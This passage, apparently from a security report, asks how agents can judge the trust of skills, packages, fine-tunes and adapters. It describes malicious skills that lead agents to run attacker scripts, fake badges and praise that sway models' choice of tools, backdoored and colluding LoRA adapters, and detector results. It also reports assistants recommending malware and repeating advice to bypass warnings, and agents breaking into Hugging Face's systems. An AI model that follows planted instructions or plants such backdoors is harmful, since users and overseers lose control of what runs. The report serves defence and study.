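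Debian then encouraged people to sign keys after a relaxed conversation. This produces fewer signatures, but each should mean more. At the 11 conferences that Wolf and González Quiroga compared, the average participant's key ended up directly connected to between 6% and 27% of the other participants' keys.

The keyring team can also remove people. In January 2015 it dropped all keys that had become too short to be safe, which shut out 252 developers, about a quarter of the project. After two and a half years, 167 of those keys still had no replacement. The researchers think most of the owners had already become inactive, so the removal probably did Debian little harm and removed many neglected keys that a thief could have used.

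Debian therefore has a central authority as well as a web of trust. The project uses the web to help decide whom to admit, and its keyring team decides whose uploads to accept. People who install Debian never have to judge a chain of strangers, because their computers check the project's own signature. A company could do the same for skills, with employees vouching for publishers and a small team keeping the list its agents use. To do this for the public, somebody would first have to build a community whose members know one another, and newcomers who live far from any member would find it harder to join.

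### Vouching for code

Rust language programmers have two tools for vouching for code instead of names. With cargo-crev, a reviewer reads a specific version of a package, then signs and publishes a verdict. Reviewers can also state how much they trust other reviewers, which gives each user a web of trust.

Mozilla's cargo-vet uses a simpler scheme. A project keeps a file of the package versions its own staff have reviewed and a list of other organizations whose reviews it accepts. If a new package or version has no acceptable review, cargo-vet's check fails. Reviewers can also approve just the differences between two versions. Mozilla uses the tool for Firefox, and Google and other organizations publish their reviews for others to import.

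Choosing a few organizations is much less work than rating hundreds of individuals, and an attacker gains nothing by inventing reviewers, because nobody has listed them. But packages those organizations don't use may go unreviewed. Cargo-vet lets a project exempt packages it already depends on and trust certain publishers without reading each release. Both options make the tool practical, but in those cases the project is again trusting packages by their origin.

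A web of trust should suit skills, which are often a few pages of text that one person can read in minutes. As with pinning, though, each review would cover only one version of the skill's folder, not anything the skill fetches later.

### XZ Utils and the patient attacker

People can also earn trust through years of useful work, as Debian's newcomers do. The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, exploited this. A developer using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. Other accounts, which now look fake, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept more help, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, after more than two years of mostly ordinary work, Jia Tan released two versions with a back door that would have let the attacker run commands on certain Linux servers through SSH.

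Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the XZ Utils backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. The compromised versions had reached the development branches of Debian and several other systems, but not Debian's stable release.

Checking the publisher would have given the wrong answer here, because Jia Tan really was a maintainer and signed the releases with the usual key. Reviewing the code had a better chance of exposing the attack but would not have been easy. The attacker had hidden most of the back door in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so someone who compared the two could have spotted it.

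A long good record is weak evidence that someone can be trusted when the reward is worth the effort of building one, and access to a large share of the world's servers was evidently worth two years of part-time work. The same work would now take much less effort, since an attacker could have AI agents write helpful contributions for many identities at once. Years of good conduct should still add some trust, because most attackers want quicker results, but they aren't a good enough reason to let one person release code that nobody else reads.

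### Webs of trust for agents

ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a public identity and lets the agent's clients post feedback about it. Anyone can create false clients, and the draft acknowledges that they could inflate an agent's reputation. Users choose which reviewers to count, which fits Cheng and Friedman's result but leaves them with the problem PGP's users had, of deciding whom to believe. The standard covers agents and the services they offer, not the skills they install, and it is unclear whether any skill registry runs a web of trust.

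An agent can do some of the tedious work that helped keep PGP's web small, such as following thousands of chains and comparing reviews. But it still needs a starting point that an attacker can't choose. If the agent picked its own trusted reviewers from their public profiles, an attacker could write profiles designed to be picked. It would be much safer if a user or employer named even three or four reviewers for the agent to start from.

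## Can agents rely on stars, downloads and claims of official status?

Few users could name reviewers for an agent to start from, so most look at popularity instead. High GitHub star or install counts suggest that many people have used a component without being harmed, though they don't identify who made it. This is good evidence only if some of those people could have noticed a problem and their reports would have had an effect.

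Suppose one user in 10,000 reads a skill closely enough to spot an attack. If 10,000 people have installed it, the chance that none of them read it that closely is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%. With 100,000 users, the chance falls to about 0.005%. A large user base would be strong evidence of safety if the count were accurate, the skill had not changed, and its popularity didn't lead people to skip reading it. In 2026, a security company and two groups of criminals showed that these conditions can fail badly.

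### AIR's landing-page skill

In June 2026 AIR, the company that later reported Plugin4Shell, published an experiment that it says took less than an hour to prepare. Its researchers wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, aimed at people without a technical background. The skill interviews users about their brand and then designs a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool.

To make the skill look popular, AIR submitted it to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars. The skill was accepted after a few days and then appeared with the repository's star count, although people had given those stars before the skill was added. AIR also ran an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

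Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones on skills.sh all rated the skill safe. It contained no malicious code, but it told the agent to follow setup instructions on an outside page that AIR controlled. The page's address resembled the name of Google's product, and at first it led to the real Stitch documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that agents would run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. AIR counted these messages and concluded that it had reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

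Outsiders have confirmed parts of this account.

| What AIR reports | Evidence from outside AIR |
|---|---|
| A popular repository accepted the skill | Hoppe traced the submission and its review on GitHub, and found the file still there |
| Every scanner it tried passed the skill | Another security company, Trail of Bits, had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier |
| The skill reached about 26,000 agents | A registry shows a similar number of installs, but not how many agents ran the script |
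| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | None |

Hoppe found the file in the public repository on September 23, three months after AIR published its report, and it still pointed to the lookalike address. Hoppe notes that the rest of the instructions would be good practice in a legitimate skill. They had the agent rely on current documentation instead of its memory and spare the user the installation details. A reviewer would have had to know Stitch's real address to see the problem.

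The registry's page for the skill, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows 27,500 installs and 37,600 stars. If every install came through skills.sh, about 95% of them would have had to end with an agent running the script for AIR's number to be right, which seems high for something people found through an ad. Some users may have installed it another way, since at least one other directory lists the skill. AIR also had a reason to prefer a large number because it was launching its own skill marketplace, as The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* points out. The method worked whatever the true number was, and AIR got the 36,000 stars by making one submission and waiting a few days.

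### Cloned skills with 1.7 million installs

Criminals did something similar on skills.sh a few weeks later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the entire repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organization with a very similar name on July 2, 2026. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on July 5, still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

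On July 11 the attacker added setup instructions that led agents to run a program for stealing passwords and access keys. That day the skills reached eighth on the registry's trending list, with 46,600 installs across six of them. By August 2 the total had passed 1.7 million.

The registry counts installs, so one person or automated system can add to that total repeatedly, and Zenity Labs stresses that it is not a count of victims. The total also combines the counts for all the skills in the family. Individual skills showed almost 300,000 installs each, so about 300,000 installations of a set of six could explain the total. The attacker may also have inflated the counts, which Zenity's account does not rule out.

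Many installs may have done no damage, because the first ones were of clean copies. The harmful instructions added later were in a secondary file that an agent was supposed to open only when it had to install or start Paperclip. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were, but the number could be far below 300,000. The count shows that the registry had recorded many installs, but not how many people had made them, whether any of them had read the files, or whether the files had changed since.

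The skills' popularity also didn't bring the scrutiny that would have made it a useful signal. They stayed up for three weeks after they became malicious, while trending on the registry's own list. When the same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI in July, outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, but according to TechRadar, anyone who had already installed them had to delete them by hand.

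### 7,600 imitation repositories

Another group of criminals relied less on the popularity of any one fake. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report from the business browser company Island, describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories created by about 6,600 profiles. More than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or tool servers. They copied or invented projects and directed visitors to a download that installed malware that steals passwords and active logins. The Hacker News (2026) notes that two other research groups had already reported fake tool servers spreading the same malware.

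One repository imitated a collection of Claude skills that had more than 67,000 stars. The fake had only 63 stars, but that could still make it look established to someone who didn't know the original. In another case, the publisher's account name differed from a real developer's by one character.

Island also found more than 600 listings for these fakes on public registries, including Glama and LobeHub. It couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted them or the registries had indexed them automatically. Some registries had copied the attackers' installation instructions. The registries were all repeating the same source, so appearing on several of them wasn't independent confirmation.

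Island measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. The true total could be higher, because most of the others stored their files in a way for which GitHub doesn't publish download counts. But the figure counts downloaded files, not infected computers, and automated or repeated downloads could make up much of it. The 200 or so repositories averaged about 70,000 downloads each, whereas the most popular of the ten AI-related examples that Island lists had only 90 stars.

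AI assistants sometimes recommended the fakes. When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free tool server for Walmart, both put a malicious repository with five stars at the top of their suggestions. Claude Code, asked to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts, recommended an honest one but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated the attacker's advice to click past a security warning. In other runs, it noticed the suspicious contents and refused. Island doesn't report how many times it tried each request, so we can't tell how often the assistants make this mistake.

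### How wording changes which tool a model picks

In Island's tests, the assistants based their recommendations partly on text the attackers had written. Several experiments have measured how much such text matters by offering models equivalent tools with different descriptions.

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 258 tasks, each with two identical tools. The researchers added a sentence to one tool's description and ran every task twice, once with each tool listed first. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original.

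| What the added text claimed | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Google developed the tool | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| Over 100,000 people trust it | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| It has over 1,000 GitHub stars | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| It has over 100,000 GitHub stars | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Someone actively maintains it | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| It is the most effective tool, and the model should use it whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |
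| Several such claims, plus a longer description and an example | 12.19 | 11.22 |

Claims that a tool was popular or had a famous developer had a modest effect on GPT-4.1 and almost none on Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 responded no more strongly to 100,000 stars than to 1,000, so it was apparently reacting to the mention of stars rather than the number. But OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering, correctly used a tool described as trusted by OpenAI in 76.0% of cases, and the identical tool without that claim in 8.8%. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences, though they didn't test this separately.

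These models are now old. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested two newer but small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, with hypotheses fixed in advance. In each trial, the model received one request and had to call exactly one of two tools. Wang added praise with no checkable information to one tool and measured the percentage-point change in how often the model chose it.

| Kind of praise | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
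|---|---|---|
| Superlatives, such as "world-class" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity among developers | +18 | +16 |
| Backing from well-known experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promises of good results | +6 | +4 |
| All four together | +44 | +43 |

Adding a real technical specification helped about as much as adding one superlative. Wang held back three kinds of task for a final check. On those tasks, the four kinds of praise together still added 35 and 31 points, but no single kind had a statistically significant effect. These smaller tests could easily have missed an effect of 15 points, so the evidence is weaker for claims of popularity alone than for praise in general.

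Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When the praised tool's numeric limit, such as maximum file size, was too low, GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 51% of trials, compared with 16% without praise. Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. When Wang removed the praise and listed the limits in separate fields, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49% when the descriptions included praise and gave the limits in ordinary prose.

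The order of the list mattered even more. When the two descriptions were identical, both models chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. A registry that lists popular components first may give them an extra advantage with some agents. In a less controlled comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second position. It also responded less to sales language than the other models, and hardly at all to any single kind of praise.

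Models can have favorites even without sales language. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models ten sets of five interchangeable tools, with 100 requests for each set. They rotated the order so that every tool came first equally often. They measured bias as

δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/5|,

where P_i is the share of requests for which the model chose tool i. A model with no preference scores 0. One that chose a single favorite half the time and split the rest evenly would score 0.3. The seven models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37, and most of them favored the same tools.

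The strongest influence the researchers identified on a model's choice of tool was how closely the tool's description matched the request. A model they trained further on text about one provider's tool also developed a stronger preference for it, so a model may favor a well-known name for reasons that don't appear in any description. The researchers propose choosing at random among the tools that fit the request. This is fairer to providers, but it would not make users safe, since a malicious tool among five suitable ones would still be chosen a fifth of the time.

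### Fake badges in SkillSec-Eval

In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) tested malicious skills with their SkillSec-Eval framework. They took 177 real skills from SkillsMP, added malicious ones and wrote 440 requests. For each request, a search program shortlisted five skills. Gemini 3.5 Flash then chose one after seeing only the names, descriptions and requested permissions. The results cover the requests for which a malicious skill reached the shortlist.

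| What the malicious skill's description contained | Model chose it | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fake badges, ratings or endorsements | 45.6% (68 of 149) | 8.7% |
| False claims, such as faster or local-only operation | 27.3% (105 of 385) | 0% |
| Text copied from an honest skill | 9.9% (16 of 162) | 2.5% |
| Orders to the model to choose it | 4.7% (9 of 192) | 3.6% |

The model was more than four times as likely to choose a malicious skill with a fake endorsement as one with copied text. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of skill reached the shortlist for different requests. Still, the model mostly resisted direct orders but often accepted fake endorsements. Training against prompt injection may help with direct orders, but it may not help with fake endorsements because they don't look like instructions.

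For the cleaned results, the researchers had Gemini remove endorsements and rewrite the descriptions in neutral language before it chose a skill. This step also dropped skills whose descriptions didn't justify their riskier permissions, so the rewriting may not explain all of the improvement. Because the same model cleaned the descriptions and chose the skill, a misleading claim it missed during cleaning could also affect its choice.

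Attackers can also fill the shortlist with copies of one skill. When the researchers used a language model to write several differently worded copies of a malicious skill, at least one copy reached the shortlist for 91.8% of requests. An agent that saw three similar skills might assume that three developers had created them independently, even if they all came from one person.

### Package names that models invent

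Coding models sometimes tell users to install packages that don't exist. An attacker who learns which names they invent can publish a package under one of those names and wait for an agent to install it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names reappeared in all ten attempts, so an attacker could predict many of them.

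Those models are several generations old, so their rates are a poor guide to how often current agents make the mistake. An agent can also look up a name before installing it. This catches an invented name that nobody has registered, but not one that an attacker has already registered.

Trust on first use doesn't help here, because an invented name has no legitimate owner and the first file the agent sees is already the attacker's. The package could also have a valid build attestation.

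An agent would be safer taking package names from the project's existing dependencies or from official documentation, and treating a name from its own memory as something to look up. It could also wait before installing a newly published package. A one-day wait would have avoided both PyPI packages in the Paperclip campaign, though not the cloned skills. TechRadar reports that Zenity Labs also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks. It is unclear whether any were names that models tend to invent.

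### Where an agent should read each signal

An author can write anything in a component's description, so a claim made there hardly changes the odds that the component is safe. The cloned Paperclip skills described the attacker's repository as the "only supported" source and warned agents away from the genuine package. An agent should check official status somewhere the component's author can't edit.

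| Signal | Where to read it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Official status | The product owner's own website, reached without using the component's links | Which account or repository the owner recognizes |
| Publisher's identity | A verified signature or the registry's account record | Who released this version |
| Endorsement | The endorser's own website or signed review | That the endorser approved something, and perhaps which version |
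| Stars | GitHub's record for the repository | Interest in the whole repository |
| Installs | The registry's counter | Recorded installs, including repeats and earlier versions |

Warning the agent about sales language is probably not enough. In Wang's less controlled tests, a warning that some tools came from commercial partners changed the choices of only one of five models. It seems better for the registry or the agent program to remove claims about popularity, endorsements and official status before the model sees the description. The model would still need to know what the component does, what its limits are and what access it requests.

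Even a registry's own install count deserves little weight. On skills.sh, the registry's counter made the cloned skills look popular even though they were malware. An agent could reasonably use such a count to choose between two skills that have passed the same checks, but not to give either one more access.

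## What does the origin of a fine-tune or adapter tell an agent?

Users who don't trust a skill's badges and install counts can read its files instead. They can't read the weights of a fine-tune or adapter, so an agent has to rely more on origin and testing, and both leave large gaps.

### What an adapter contains

A language model keeps what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, which is expensive. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original matrices alone and trains two small ones to go with each matrix it adapts. If W is an original matrix and A and B are the small ones, the model then uses

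W + BA.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. At rank 16, A reduces 4,096 incoming values to 16, and B expands those 16 to 4,096 outputs. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of such a pair as rank × (inputs + outputs), which here is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers. W has about 16.8 million, so the pair is about 0.8% of its size. An adapter file contains pairs like this for many of the model's matrices, and none of the numbers is a human-readable instruction.

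The advantage of an adapter over a full fine-tune is that the user gets only the adapter from a stranger, instead of the whole model. The user can download the base model from its maker, check its hash and then add the adapter.

### Code in the file and behavior in the weights

A downloaded model can do harm if its file runs code when a program loads it, or if its weights make the model behave badly.

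Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain commands that run during loading. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of their layout, so loading a safetensors file runs no code from it. Some model repositories also include Python scripts, which the loading program may run if the user allows it. An agent can avoid most of the risk from such code by accepting only safetensors files and refusing to run the scripts.

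Weights in a safe format can still contain a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behavior when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes tool-using models with backdoors that made them leak users' data. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a user who tried such a model on ordinary tasks would probably not notice the backdoor.

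### What the undetectability theorem proves

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly plant a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Whether the bank could detect the backdoor depends on which of two kinds of access it has to the model, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

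If the bank can only send inputs and see the answers, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The altered model reverses its decision when certain digits of an application form a valid digital signature, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find an application on which the two models differ. The proof assumes only that digital signatures are secure. But a bank that could inspect the weights might find the part of the model that checks signatures.

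The stronger theorem holds even if the bank sees every weight and all the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure but hides a pattern in the random numbers the procedure uses. To detect the pattern, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights.

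Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume it may have a backdoor. That is sensible advice, but the stronger theorem doesn't cover the deep networks behind language models or the adapters people train for them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also describes a weakness that two other researchers had noticed in the random Fourier features version of the backdoor. Someone without the secret key can efficiently outperform the backdoor at finding inputs that fool the model, so it gives its owner no special power.

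Newer proofs cover models closer to the ones people use. Bogdanov and colleagues study deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Their backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same, which is far less than making a language model write chosen text.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor for common types of already trained image classifier. The backdoor worked on more than 93% of images in one standard dataset, but it lowered accuracy on normal images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The paper's proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with random noise added, so it doesn't rule out telling the backdoored model from the original. An earlier proof does extend to language models, but it needs a cryptographic tool that Bogdanov and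 colleagues describe as far from practical.

Backdoors installed by poisoning training data, the usual method in experiments on adapters, are in theory easier to defend against. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the attacker has to teach the model the trigger rule. If the attacker's procedure needs 1,000 examples, each labeled as containing the trigger or not, a defender with 1,000 similar examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker could not prevent this by choosing a rule too hard to learn, because the model could not learn it either. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted this kind of reconstruction.

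However, someone checking a downloaded adapter has no examples of the trigger, and finding some may be the hardest part. The proof also doesn't apply to publishers who edit weights directly. Theory therefore doesn't settle how often a user could find a backdoor in an ordinary adapter.

### Backdooring an adapter takes little data

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to recognize prompt injections. The poisoned adapters had a backdoor that made them label any prompt harmless if it began with a citation of a certain internet standard. In the first experiment, 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training data, made the backdoor work every time. The adapter's accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as without poisoning. A developer who installed this adapter to protect an agent would have let the attacker bypass that protection.

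A larger model needed only about 15 poisoned examples. With 25 examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time on a rank-8 adapter and every time at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on the real task hardly changed. A low rank may therefore make a backdoor harder to plant, but it doesn't prevent one.

### Adapters that are harmful only together

Users often load several adapters at once, so attackers can pass checks that examine each one separately. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes a pair of adapters, one for imitating Shakespeare's style and one for mathematics. The model Qwen2.5-7B complied with none of the harmful requests in one test set when either adapter was loaded alone. With both loaded, it complied with 100% of them according to one automated judge and 91% according to another, even though the requests contained no trigger phrase.

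This is possible because the model with both adapters uses the weights W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, and checking each adapter separately doesn't test that combination. *LoRango* (2026) reports a similar attack on image generators. A matched pair of adapters replaced the requested image with the attacker's choice about 98% of the time, compared with 3–5% for either adapter alone. The attack still worked at least 87% of the time when the user had also loaded four unrelated adapters.

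A hub with 10,000 adapters would have to test almost 50 million pairs, and far more groups of three, but an individual user needs to test only the combination they plan to use. The attacker also has to persuade the user to load both adapters, for example by recommending one in the other's description. An agent could treat such a recommendation as a reason for more testing.

Other attacks don't need a matched pair. *LoRATK* shows that an attacker can train one backdoor adapter and merge it into many useful ones without further training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) later tested this method and found that merging changed accuracy on the useful task by about one percentage point or less. An attacker could therefore copy a popular adapter, add the backdoor and publish the result as an update that works about as well as the original.

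*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker controls only one model. The model's backdoor stays inactive until someone merges the model with another, which changes the weights slightly and activates the backdoor. The person who merges them may be honest, and would publish the backdoored result under their own name.

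### How well detectors work

Some detectors look only at the weights. *PEFTGuard* (2024), which described itself as the first detector for backdoored adapters, works this way. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that a backdoor is usually a simple rule, so it should concentrate an adapter's changes in a few directions. One of their measures is

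E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ),

where r is the rank and each σ is the strength of the change in one direction, with the strongest first. If a rank-16 adapter spread its changes evenly, E would be 1/16, or about 0.06. Using several such measures, they trained a separate detector for each of three model families, and each one correctly sorted 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters. The poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the ones in the training set, so the perfect score says little about new attacks.

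Lelle's results suggest that such detectors may not transfer well from one model to another. One measure of the weights perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a model with 7 billion, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The random numbers used at the start of training affected the weights more than the poisoning did.

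Lelle's other detector did transfer. It runs the adapter on prompts with various added phrases and looks for unusual changes in the answers. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, it caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones. But one of its two measures failed completely on a different trigger made of common words.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, compared the two approaches on a small model that writes code. The backdoor made the code send web requests to the wrong address. A script summarized each fine-tune's weight changes by listing the words they affected most, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the summary. Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of 48 backdoored adapters. These adapters changed only part of the network, which left half of the summary empty.

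Running the models worked much better. Bulut gave the base model and the adapted one six ordinary tasks without the trigger, then listed the words that the adapter had made more likely. From this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. The backdoor had evidently changed the model's ordinary behavior a little. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need example tasks in which the hidden rule could affect the output.

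A third approach tries to recover the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research toward a practical scanner for models with public weights. The scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples memorized during training, then searches them for repeated phrases. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models.

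The scanner depends on the model outputting what it memorized, which may not happen often. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a Harry Potter backdoor. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to it.

Some backdoors also have no trigger phrase to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) examined models that misbehaved whenever the user asked for a particular kind of task. A trigger-finding scanner gave the poisoned models a median score of 0.14 and the clean ones 0.17, so it couldn't tell them apart.

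False alarms are also a problem. In its first trial, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three backdoored models but marked all five clean ones as suspicious. A detector that raised no false alarms in testing may still raise many on a large hub, because most tests included few clean models. The last column below gives the highest false-alarm rate consistent with each test at 95% confidence.

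| Detector | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | False-alarm rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for each model family | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 6% |
| Bulut, full fine-tunes, from weights | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 4% |
| Microsoft | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 100% |

*TokenScanner* (2026), a detector for image adapters, provides stronger evidence of a low false-positive rate. It flagged none of 120 clean adapters in each of its settings, which puts the rate below about 2.5%.

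If one fine-tune in 1,000 had a backdoor like Bulut's, about 4% of the models flagged by that weight review would have one. That would justify a closer look at any flagged model. Neither Bulut nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

### Why an honest author is not enough

Honest authors can publish harmful models without knowing it, for example by starting from a model that already has a dormant backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself triggers the backdoor, so the original model would pass a test of its behavior.

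Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety behavior. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that produced harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models are old, and newer ones may be less affected. But the explanation is plausible for any model: a dataset in which the model always helps can partly undo its training to refuse.

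Training on flawed data can also change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a class. A well-meaning author who carelessly collected bad code could cause the same problem.

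Even a careful review of the training data can miss traits that the data passes on to a model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any lists that didn't fit a strict format and trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful traits also passed through numbers this way. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models.

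This matters because many authors train on text that another model wrote. To judge the risk, a user would need to know which model wrote the text and whether that model shares a base model with the fine-tune. Usually only the author can provide that information, since inspecting the weights or the text would not reveal the problem.

Some behavior that users would object to is deliberate and comes from a well-known company. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found that prompts on politically sensitive topics about China stood out more than any other group in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper attributes this to censorship that Alibaba trained into the model. Other publishers advertise that they have removed safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July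 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored". Such a tag is useful to an agent, but its absence doesn't show that a model's safeguards still work.

### How model hubs establish origin

Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face. The publisher can name the base model on the model's page, but this is only a claim. Hugging Face marks some organizations as verified, which helps a user tell a company's real account from an imitation. The mark doesn't show how the company trained a particular model.

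Signatures can tie the files to a publisher more firmly. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the configuration files as well as the weights, and signs the list of hashes with either the publisher's own key or Sigstore. NVIDIA had begun signing models in its own catalog the month before. Hugging Face did not require signatures at the time, and it is unclear how many of its models have one.

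A signature doesn't show what went into the training. A build attestation could list the base model and the data, but it would be harder to check than one for ordinary software. Someone would have to repeat the training, and the same data and settings often produce slightly different weights on different hardware.

Hugging Face names have the same weakness as GitHub names. In September 2025, Unit 42 reported that when an author deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could register the name and put a different model at the old address. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered some models under abandoned names. Unit 42 registered a few of these names and ran its own code inside both services. Google began checking daily for abandoned models. A user can avoid the problem by pinning a model to a hash of its files instead of its name.

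Attackers can also impersonate a company without using an abandoned name. Forbes reported in October 2024 that attackers had set up fake Hugging Face profiles for companies including Meta. Users downloaded one model, falsely attributed to the genetic testing company 23andMe, thousands of times before anyone noticed that it contained code to steal passwords for cloud services.

An attacker who broke into the hub could replace models and keep their original names. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got into part of Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to July 9–13 and reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

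These findings are reassuring, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that they cover only what the investigators examined. Users who had recorded a model's hash before July 9 could compare it with the current file's hash. A publisher's signature would let new users check the file too, because an intruder who controlled the hub could not sign a new file with a key the publisher kept elsewhere.

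### Testing a model's ancestry

Some tests can check a publisher's claim about the base model by comparing the two models' outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena sent the same prompts to two models and counted how often both models produced the same next word. If a model agreed with its supposed parent much more often than unrelated models did, the test classified it as a descendant. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true descendants.

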